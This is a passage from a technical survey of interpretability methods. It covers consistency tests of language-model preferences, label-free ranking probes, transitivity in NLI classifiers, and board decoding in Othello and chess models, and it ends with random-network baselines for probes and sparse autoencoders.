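Wasson and colleagues applied the tests to moral judgments. They asked five models which of two acts was worse, for example throwing a cat across a room or taking the family car in defiance of a father's orders. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, authority or loyalty. The seven principles make 21 pairs. They used six sets of acts, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each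 model instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the first test, 8 the second and 13 the third. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test on 10 of its 12 sets and the second on 6. Coin flips would give a transitive pattern for seven items only 0.24% of the time, so these results are far better than chance. A low cycle rate, like the one Mazeika and colleagues reported, can still make many sets fail, because a set of seven items contains 35 triples and fails if even one is cyclic. A cycle rate of 1% could leave a cycle in up to 35% of such sets.

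The effect of presentation order is harder to justify. Swapping which act came first was enough to change the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the most important principle to the second least important.

When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages, although it had failed on every individual set.

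Averaging over presentation orders can create a ranking that the model follows in neither order. Suppose the probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 with one presentation order and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.95 with the other. The first set forms a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x, and the second forms the reverse cycle. The averages are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.525, which fit the ranking x, y, z.

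Mazeika and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before looking for cycles, so this objection applies to their method. Pooling cancels the bias if a model favours whichever option comes first, but it is misleading if the effect of position depends on the options. Testing each presentation order separately would show which is happening. Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning in all five models, and they do not know whether deliberation would make the rankings more stable.

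*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used a simpler task, in which twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The choices were transitive or nearly so, but moving an investment to another place in the list could still change the value a model attached to it. Adding a plainly worse option could also change how strongly the model preferred one of the others.

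Buchanan and Foster also prove that the standard way of choosing a token is a random utility model. A language model scores each possible token, and choosing one by the usual formula is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each score and taking the highest total. A utility model will therefore fit any single question exactly, even if the language model always answers "A". The fit is informative only if the same utilities also predict choices on other questions and when the answer options are in other positions.

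### Many scales fit the same choices

Economists test whether spending decisions are consistent. Suppose an apple costs $2 and a loaf of bread costs $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four apples and one loaf. One apple and four loaves would have cost only $6, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. Then the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one apple and four loaves, although the first basket would now have cost $6. The shopper fails the test because no sensible utility function explains both purchases.

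By Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, if a finite set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of purchases, then some utility function explains all the purchases and never rates a basket lower for containing more. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are by how far the budgets must shrink in these comparisons before the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, each $9 must shrink to $6, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67.

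Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on the index in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for contradictory choices. Andrews also mentions a flaw in the index, which can equal 1 despite a contradiction if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

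We can learn little about what the shopper values from even a perfect score. A model that always spends all its money on apples scores 1. Its purchases fit the utility function "number of apples", but they also fit "ten times the number of apples plus the number of loaves", as long as an apple always costs less than ten times as much as a loaf. Bread is worthless under the first function but not under the second, and we can't tell from the purchases which is right.

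The axioms of expected utility leave even more room. Take any quantity Q that has a value for each outcome, such as the number of letters in its name. "Bicycle" has seven letters, "parrot" six and "car" three. Now rank lotteries by the average of Q. An even chance of a bicycle or a car averages five letters, so it ranks below the parrot and above the car. This ranking satisfies all four of the standard axioms:

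- Completeness and transitivity hold because the averages are numbers, and any two numbers can be compared.
- Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not change which is better. If L has a higher average than M, then p·Q(L) + (1 − p)·Q(N) is higher than p·Q(M) + (1 − p)·Q(N).
- Continuity says that some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one. A 75% chance of the bicycle and a 25% chance of the car averages six letters, the same as the parrot.

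The same argument works for alphabetical position or fame, and Hänni admitted this weakness in his axioms for utilities. So the lottery results of Mazeika and colleagues do not show that the scale measures value, but they do rule out some cruder explanations. If a model simply chose the longer answer, it would choose a lottery over any of its prizes, because describing a lottery takes more words.

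Fame is a more plausible rival explanation for a consistent ranking. A model that ranked paintings by fame would choose the more famous of any two, and would name the most famous when asked which to save from a fire. Its free answers would match its fitted utilities even if it placed no value on saving anything. A model that predicted which outcome most people would approve of could also produce this match. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models are more similar to each other, and they suggest overlapping training data as the reason. We would expect this similarity whether the models had learned a common picture of human opinion from that data or acquired common values from it.

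### Ordering items by their activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activation for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as utilities fitted separately for each outcome. A linear function of the activation therefore contains much of the information needed to predict the choices, before the model compares outcomes. But the researchers trained the probes on the choices, so a probe that measured how famous an outcome is would do equally well if fame determined the choices.

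Contrast-consistent ranking is a method of looking for a scale without choices or labels. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) developed it from contrast-consistent search. To rank countries by size, they gave the model a sentence for each country, such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank. They recorded the activation at the blank and used a linear probe to turn it into a score s between 0 and 1.

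A probe that gives each item a single number can never produce a ranking with a cycle, whatever the activations represent. Transitivity is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a value or scale in the model. The training objective needs another criterion for choosing a direction in the activations.

One objective considers two items at a time:

L = min[ max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) ], with m = 0.2.

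A's score should exceed B's by at least m = 0.2, or B's should exceed A's by that much. The loss for this condition simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|), so it depends only on how far apart the two scores are. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4 have no loss, and scores of 0.55 and 0.50 have a loss of 0.15, regardless of which country is larger.

A second objective uses three items and requires the first to be clearly closer to the second than to the third. The third objective covers the whole list. With four items, the probe gives each item four readings, which should be 1000, 1100, 1110 or 1111 depending on its rank. If each rank occurs once, the four columns of readings sum to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The loss penalises other sums, as well as readings that are not close to 0 or 1.

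For all three objectives, the total loss stays the same if we reassign the same scores to the items in a different order. All 120 orders of a five-item list are equally good, and with so few items and hundreds of dimensions, a linear probe can usually produce any of them. Success must therefore depend on the activations and the training procedure, which may favour the right scale because the sentences name it and differ mainly along it.

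Stoehr and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, with tasks that included ranking adjectives by intensity, product reviews by how favourable they were, and lakes, countries and planets by size. On two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than the models' own answers to prompts did. The gap was narrower on a model with seven billion parameters, which gave better answers than the small models. The objective that compares three items worked best overall.

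Like contrast-consistent search, the method does not determine which end of a scale is the top, so the researchers used whichever direction scored better. If they did so separately for each list, a random order of five items would get about 66% of pairs right on average. Stoehr and colleagues consider the ambiguity less of a problem for rankings than for truth, because the order is readable either way. Someone who knows one large country and one small one can tell which way a ranking by size runs. But if nobody knew any of the answers on a scale of danger or preference, the direction would be the most important thing to find out.

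A stronger test used separate lists for training and testing. The probes still ordered the test lists correctly, especially when the lists were similar to each other, and did not do much worse than probes trained with labels.

Farquhar and colleagues argued that contrast-consistent search finds whatever is most prominent. Stoehr and colleagues reply that this concern affects them less because they mainly want accurate rankings, which they check on unseen lists. This is a fair defence of the method for ranking when labels are available to check the results, but it does not help on a scale that has no labels.

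### Orders in which some things cannot be compared

Some relations, such as entailment, are transitive but don't place everything on one scale. If one sentence entails a second and the second entails a third, the first should entail the third, but in many pairs neither sentence entails the other. *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels* (Wu and Last, 2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it.

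They created a third sentence by replacing one word of the hypothesis with its antonym, had the classifier label all the pairs, and checked whether its labels were consistent with each other. For example, one classifier labeled a premise about possible future regulation as entailing "Regulation is a possibility for the future". It labeled that sentence as contradicting "Regulation is a possibility for the past", but labeled the premise as entailing both.

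The table shows how often, in percent, four classifiers broke each rule on sentences from MNLI, a standard dataset. The last row gives the rate for labels chosen at random.

| Classifier | Entails + entails → entails | Entails + contradicts → contradicts | Neutral + entails → does not contradict | Neutral + contradicts → does not entail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 8.0 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 8.8 | 27.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
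| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| ModernBERT | 9.9 | 35.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Random labels | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Wu and Last conclude that the first two rules are harder for the classifiers than the last two. Part of the difference arises because the first two require one particular label, while the others only forbid one. Compared with random labels, the classifiers did about equally well on the first and third rules, but they have a real weakness on the second. Wu and Last suspect that the classifiers rely on superficial cues, which would be especially misleading for this rule because its two hypotheses differ by only one word.

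Some of the violations may come from the test itself. Replacing a word automatically can produce nonsense, and a filter meant to remove such sentences was right only 82% of the time. The labels may also mean something looser than logical entailment. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (2026) quotes the wording used in building MNLI, which describes an entailed hypothesis as "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". Appropriateness need not be transitive. If we hear that Pip is a penguin, we can say that Pip is a bird, and if we hear only that Pip is a bird, we would normally assume that Pip can fly, but we would not assume this if we heard that Pip is a penguin.

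"Is a kind of" is another transitive relation, and its direction matters. Every abelian group (a group where combining two elements in either order gives the same result) is a group, but not every group is abelian. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tests whether concept vectors capture such relations between mathematical structures. A concept vector is the average activation for texts about a concept minus the average over all concepts. It can be used to score how strongly any text is about that concept.

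A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but a text about groups is usually not about abelian groups in particular. Texts about abelian groups should therefore score higher on "group" than texts about groups score on "abelian group". Across 520 pairs in which one structure is a kind of another, Gangloff found the expected difference in only 54% to 59% of cases, which was not distinguishable from chance. The vectors did reflect how closely two concepts are related. Texts scored 0.42 on a broader concept three steps away and 0.26 on one five steps away, where 1 is the score of texts about that concept itself. But simple word statistics from the texts showed the same pattern, and it disappeared from the vectors once Gangloff removed what those statistics explained.

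The models did represent the direction, in information that the concept vectors missed but another linear function could read. Gangloff trained probes with labels to judge statements such as "x is a group", and tested them on structures left out of training. The hardest cases were near misses, in which an object belongs to the broader category but not to the narrower one. The probes scored about 0.85 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 with a 32-billion-parameter one, where guessing would score 0.5.

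Gangloff got better results with vectors built by averaging activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is x a group?" and subtracting the average for objects that are not groups. These vectors separated members from non-members with scores of 0.82 to 0.89 on objects not used to build them. This method requires labels, since someone has to know which objects are groups. On ordinary texts about the objects, however, the vectors passed at most two of six closely matched comparisons, such as identifying which of two groups is abelian.

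## What do the rules of a board game reveal about a decoded board?

Checking a board decoded from a network's activations against the rules of the game can show that the board is wrong, but passing the check doesn't prove it correct, because many wrong boards are also legal. Board games are still useful for studying structural checks, because researchers can run a check without labels and then replay the moves to compute the true position and find which errors the check missed.

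### A network trained only on moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, two black and two white, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue games of Othello. It has eight layers, and each activation vector contains 512 numbers. The 60 tokens are moves, such as C5, with one for each square that is empty at the start. The model received sequences of moves but not the rules or the boards. One version learned from about 140,000 tournament games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

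On new games, the most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the version trained on tournament games. Before training, the figure was 93.29%. To test whether the model had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

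### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty, using labels from a program that replayed the moves. Linear probes misread at least 20% of the squares. Non-linear probes misread only 1.7% in the best layer, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead used linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, with 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

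The change from colour to ownership matters because the player to move alternates. That player's discs are black on black's turns and white on white's turns. If the network stores ownership, a probe for colour has to output "black" for both "mine, on black's turn" and "yours, on white's turn". No weighted sum of ownership and turn can do that, but a non-linear probe can. The linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to predict colour, whereas the network stored ownership linearly.

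Some of this accuracy requires little computation, because a square stays filled once someone has played there and the player who placed a disc often still owns it. Garg measured a floor for accuracy by testing how well a classifier can reconstruct the board from a record of who placed each disc, without working out which discs changed colour. The floor was 80% for black, white and empty, where guessing gives 46%. Garg's linear probe for colour reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for ownership reached 99%, with a floor of 81%, and recovered 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The network must therefore carry information about captures in a form that a linear function can read.

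Garg's non-linear probe for colour recovered only 45% of the gap. The accuracy Li and colleagues reported for their probe would be about 90% on the same scale, so a low share can be due to a weak probe.

These accuracies are averages over squares. If its errors are independent, a probe that reads 98% of squares correctly gets all 64 right on about 27% of boards (0.98⁶⁴), and one that reads 99.6% correctly does so on about 77%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since one missed capture can give a whole row of discs the wrong colour. An accuracy of 98% means an average of 1.28 wrong squares per board, and the share of perfect boards could be anything from zero to 98%, depending on how the errors cluster.

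Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares of the board correctly. They found that the share of positions with no such layer grew towards the end of the game.

### Three uses of legality

Researchers can apply the rules to the model's moves, to the decoded board, or to the two together:

| Question | Does it require the true position? |
|---|---|
| Are the model's moves legal? | Yes |
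| Is the decoded board legal? | No |
| Are the model's moves legal on the decoded board? | No |

Judging the model's moves requires the true position, because a move may be legal in one position and illegal in another. The true position serves as a label, although it is easy to compute in a game. The other questions can be answered with only the rules and a decoded board, but the probes in these studies were trained on labels to decode boards.

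Li and colleagues, like many researchers since, checked whether the model's moves were legal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compared chess moves with decoded boards, but only for moves that were illegal in the true position. Li and colleagues also compared the decoded boards with the true position, as did Nanda and colleagues. This is a stricter test than checking whether the boards are legal.

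Someone who knows the rules, the starting position and every move can replay the game and work out exactly what the board must be. Legality alone is a much weaker constraint, but it is closer to what researchers have when they study a model's beliefs, where there is no game to replay.

### How many boards does legality exclude?

With three options per square, there are 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ ways to fill an Othello board. A common estimate, from Victor Allis's 1994 thesis on games, is that about 10²⁸ positions can occur in play. By that estimate, about one in 340 random fillings would be legal.

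Legality excludes far more in chess. Each square is empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, so there are 13⁶⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁷¹ ways to fill the board. John Tromp estimated from random samples that about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions are legal, or about one in 4 × 10²⁶ of the possible fillings. This ratio is rough because his count also distinguishes positions by whose turn it is and by castling rights.

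A legality test is thus extremely powerful against random chess boards and moderately powerful against random Othello boards. It can't identify the right board in either game, since 10²⁸ candidates remain in Othello and far more in chess. When a trained probe decodes a board incorrectly, usually only a few squares are wrong, so the board is much more likely to be legal than a random one.

The check is stricter if it also uses the number of moves played. After one move in Othello, only four positions are possible. At any point, the number of discs must be four plus the number of moves, the centre squares must be full, and the discs must form a single connected group. These conditions are easy to test, but a board can meet them all and still be impossible. For example, if the discs after one move fill the centre and one neighbouring square, they can't all be white, because black has just moved.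 Proving that a position can occur may require searching backwards through possible games.

### Wrong boards that pass

Suppose black opens with C5. This captures the white disc on D5, so black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, and white has one on E4. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. The table shows how three wrong boards would do if the model correctly predicted those three replies:

| Decoded board | Squares right | Legal position? | Predicted replies that are legal on it |
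|---|---|---|---|
| The true position | 64 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| The position before the last move | 62 | yes | 2 of 3 |
| The true position, rotated by half a turn | 60 | yes | 0 of 3 |
| The true position, reflected in the diagonal through D5 and E4 | 62 | yes | 3 of 3 |

A probe that always lagged one move behind would always produce a legal board. The lag could be detected from the number of discs or from the model's reply C6, which is impossible in the earlier position. The rotated board has the right number of discs, but none of the model's replies is legal on it.

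The reflected board passes every check because it is the position black would have reached by opening with D6, and white has the same three replies there. The difference appears on black's next turn. After C5 and C6, black can play D6, but the reflected board already has a disc there.

Checking a decoded board against the rules of Othello can't detect a reflection of both the board and the moves, because the rules treat the two halves of the board alike. To rule out a reflection, a researcher has to know which square each token stands for. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares scrambled. They fitted linear probes for each version and compared the probes' directions. The two sets had almost no similarity at first, but after a single rotation of the activation space in each layer, their similarity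 was 0.98. The network had apparently learned the same structure twice, with only the names of the squares changed.

Chawla and colleagues also studied a variant in which a move captures only the two outermost discs of a trapped row. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. A probe that tracked the variant's board during an ordinary game would place discs on the right squares and get only some of their colours wrong, so the number of discs, the centre squares and the connected group would all look correct.

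### Editing the board

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations and observed the model's moves, an approach that also works outside board games. They chose one square and adjusted the activation at the last move until the probe's output for that square changed. If the model uses the decoded board, it should then predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

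The tests used 1,000 edited boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that no game can reach. If N moves were legal on the edited board, the researchers compared them with the model's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones.

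The model can't have seen the unreachable boards in training, so it could not have memorized which moves were legal there. It must have computed them from the edited board, at least approximately. This also makes legality harder to use as a check on the probe. If activations can represent an impossible board, the probe may be correctly reading an illegal position from a network that has tracked the game incorrectly.

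Nanda and colleagues made the edits much simpler by adding a probe's direction to the activations in each layer, for example the direction for "mine" at a square that held an opponent's disc. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. Editing a single layer usually wasn't enough, perhaps because later layers still had access to the original information. In an example from Li and colleagues, the network restored the original disc in the next layer, and the edit persisted only after they repeated it in later layers.

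In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once, again with almost no errors. Before each edit, they checked that the new board contained no isolated groups of discs. They tried ten strengths for every edit in every test case, which would make the results look better than they should if they kept only the best one.

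A standard linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead learned one vector per square, one per state, and a way of combining them. Their probe was just as accurate with about 58% as many parameters. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, even though the training labels did not include which squares were neighbours. This suggests that the probe found more of the board's structure than its labels contained, although some of the pattern could arise because neighbouring squares tend to hold similar discs.

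### Legal moves without a complete board

The edits show that changing the encoded board changes the moves, but not that the model always needs the board to find a legal move. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board was read correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when the researchers required the probes to read only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

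Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simple shortcut may predict legal moves nearly as well as a complete board. But edits to the decoded board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of a model that makes legal moves without any information about the board. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

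The openings C5 and D6 illustrate the same problem in Othello. They lead to different boards with identical legal replies, so a model could confuse them and still predict the next move perfectly. Only a longer continuation can reveal the mistake. For example, C6 followed by D6 is legal after the opening C5 but not after the opening D6, because D6 is already occupied.

Longer continuations cause more errors in practice. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when predicting one move. When they generated two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

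### Are equal positions treated alike?

Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no probe. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. For example, C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same Othello board with white to move. The same continuations are legal after both sequences, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both. We can check this without knowing which continuations are legal.

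The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%. For each pair of sequences that led to the same board, they sampled 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. If it failed to accept even one, the pair failed.

They also tested pairs of sequences that led to different boards. Here they asked what share of the differences the model made between the two were real, and what share of the real differences it made. This part does require knowing which continuations are legal. The results for the two versions of Othello-GPT were:

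| Training | Same board treated alike | Model's distinctions that are real | Real distinctions that the model makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on tournament games failed almost every time on pairs with the same board. Yet Li and colleagues had used non-linear probes to decode about 90% of its squares correctly, so a model can fail this test even when a probe decodes its board fairly accurately.

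The score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. This version learned to imitate strong players, who avoid many legal moves, and the order of the earlier moves may be a clue to who is playing. If the probability of a poor move falls from 1.1% to 0.9% and crosses the threshold, the pair can fail even if the model has tracked the board perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity object to the method's reliance on such a threshold.

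A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues does not have this weakness. They let each model play out games but occasionally replaced its move with a random legal one. The version trained on tournament games completed only 66% of its games without an illegal move when they replaced 1% of the moves, and 5% when they replaced 10%. The version trained on random games stayed at 97% or above. The comparison favours that version because it had trained on random moves, but the other version's drop is too large to be explained by a threshold.

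The researchers found similar failures in models trained on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were possible, and linear probes identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But the models treated equal positions alike in only 5% to 50% of cases. A test that looked only one turn ahead did not detect this failure in the best model, which scored 100%.

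### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity looked for legal games that would lead a chess model to make an illegal move. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

An attacker then played white against each model from 1,000 openings. At every turn, the most effective attacker chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against all 12 models trained on random games, it forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games. Each of the 24 models made at least one illegal move.

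Models trained on strong human or computer play seemed more reliable, but this was partly because they kept the game in familiar positions. For one model trained on 16 million human games, the attack succeeded in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Many models also became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change after move 150, so a model that relied only on the current position should not have this problem.

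Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess board from the last layer. If the model's moves depended on this board, an attacker who chose moves that confused the probe should have caused many illegal moves. But the attack was weak, succeeding only about 6% of the time against the standard model trained on human games. The same model made illegal moves in 29% of games when its opponent simply played the moves the model predicted as most likely.

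The researchers then checked the illegal moves from this attack against the decoded board. Suppose a model moves its rook from a1 to a8 although its own pawn stands on a2. If the probe fails to detect the pawn, the move is legal on the decoded board, and a wrong board could explain the mistake. If the probe does detect the pawn, the move is illegal on the decoded board too. For models trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. For the two smallest collections, the share was 26% to 58%.

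For the larger collections, at least 81% of these illegal moves therefore conflicted with the decoded board, and someone could have noticed the conflict without knowing the true position. But to use such conflicts to flag illegal moves, we would also need to know how often legal moves conflict with the decoded board, which these figures do not include.

Training a model to predict the board as well as the next move barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers also compared the change to the last activation that would improve the decoded board with the change that would improve the next move, and found that the two directions were almost perpendicular. They conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in how most of the models choose moves.

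The evidence supports this conclusion for the board read from the last layer. It is much weaker for the network as a whole, because Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the network's representation of the board to see whether its moves changed. By the last layer, the network may already have used the board to select its move, and what remains there may have no further effect. The edits to Othello-GPT covered several layers, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

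### Finding illegal moves without decoding a board

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of illegal moves in how Othello-GPT's activations change during a game. They fed the model games containing an illegal move and measured the distance between consecutive activations,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

where z_t is the activation at move t. Typical distances vary over the course of a game, so they used 2,000 legal games to find the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for each move. They then computed

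g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t,

which is positive when the step is shorter than usual. The score for a possible violation at move t compares the four values of g from that move onwards with the four before it:

S_t = √2 × (average of g_t to g_{t+3} − average of g_{t−4} to g_{t−1}).

For example, if the average is 0 before the move and 0.5 from the move onwards, the score is 0.71. The score tended to peak at the illegal move, which means the activations changed less than usual from that point on.

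An illegal move had a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The method did better on moves that captured nothing (76%) than on moves to a square that was already occupied (60%). Measuring distances in the outputs of the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%, but picking the best one requires labels.

The detector needs no labels for illegal moves, but it does need games that are known to be legal. It also uses the three moves after the one in question, so it can't flag a move until those have been played. It detects unusual changes in the activations rather than testing moves against the rules of Othello, so an unusual but legal move might also be flagged. Cao and colleagues found considerable overlap between the scores of legal and illegal moves.

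### Do different models learn the same board?

Yuan and Søgaard compared the activations of different models with each other, without using a board. They borrowed a technique for translating words without a dictionary. It looks for a linear map from one model's activations to another's that can fool a separate network trained to tell the two sets apart, and then refines the map. If both models represent the same board in different coordinates, the map should bring their activations for the same position close together.

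For seven pairs of models, they reported average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97 after this alignment. They consider this stronger evidence that language models learn the Othello board than probes provide.

Some similarity can arise by chance, since a flexible map can align things that have nothing in common. When Chawla and colleagues aligned random sets of probe directions by rotation, the similarity was about 0.68. Their setting was different, but the result suggests that a score such as 0.73 means little without a baseline measured in the same setting.

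Yuan and Søgaard's method also sometimes gave higher similarity scores without matched examples than with them. For BART and Mistral trained on random games, the similarity was 0.97 without information about which activations came from the same position, and 0.79 with it. Matched examples should have helped, so the score may partly measure something other than whether activations from the same position match. Two models could also have similar activations because both encode the number of moves played or which squares are filled, neither of which requires knowledge of captures.

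After training on only 20,000 random games each, the models in the seven pairs still chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not yet a reliable record of the board.

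## What further evidence separates the claimed feature from one that merely passes?

Several kinds of evidence can expose spurious features that pass a structural check, but each exposes only some of them. Comparing the model with untrained networks eliminates features that were already in the text, and testing on new wordings or new rules eliminates many that ignore the text's meaning. Interventions can show whether the model uses a feature. Choosing among the remaining features usually takes a few labels.

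### Random networks and meaningless tasks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a safeguard for neural networks, which is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

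p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" reveals a lot about its sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

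Another experiment read the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

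Structural checks can use the same baseline, a random network. Its activations can encode the word "not", an added word or the last word of the text, so if a search finds equally consistent directions there, the search's success in the trained network is no evidence of learning. Random directions in the trained network are also a useful baseline, since they did almost as well as contrast-consistent search (CCS) in experiments by Fry and colleagues. But neither baseline can rule out that the search found a different learned feature, such as sentiment or popular belief.

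In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also testing probes on the same trained network with a meaningless control task. Each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. If it does nearly as well on this task as on real parts of speech, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. For a label-free search, we can check whether a probe can reach an equally low loss while giving answers chosen by coin flips. This check catches probes that are too flexible for the amount of data, but not probes that track popular belief instead of truth.

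### Sparse autoencoders fail some of these tests

Sparse autoencoders, which look for directions without labels, have done badly against random baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model described what activated each direction, and the researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to pick out the activating tokens. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights.

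These descriptions may be correct, because a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, and a direction that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while most directions in random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. Measuring how abstract the directions are can therefore separate trained models from random ones even when the usual score cannot.

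*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each direction is, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activation. Baselines with one of these parts wholly or mostly random scored close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which means changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

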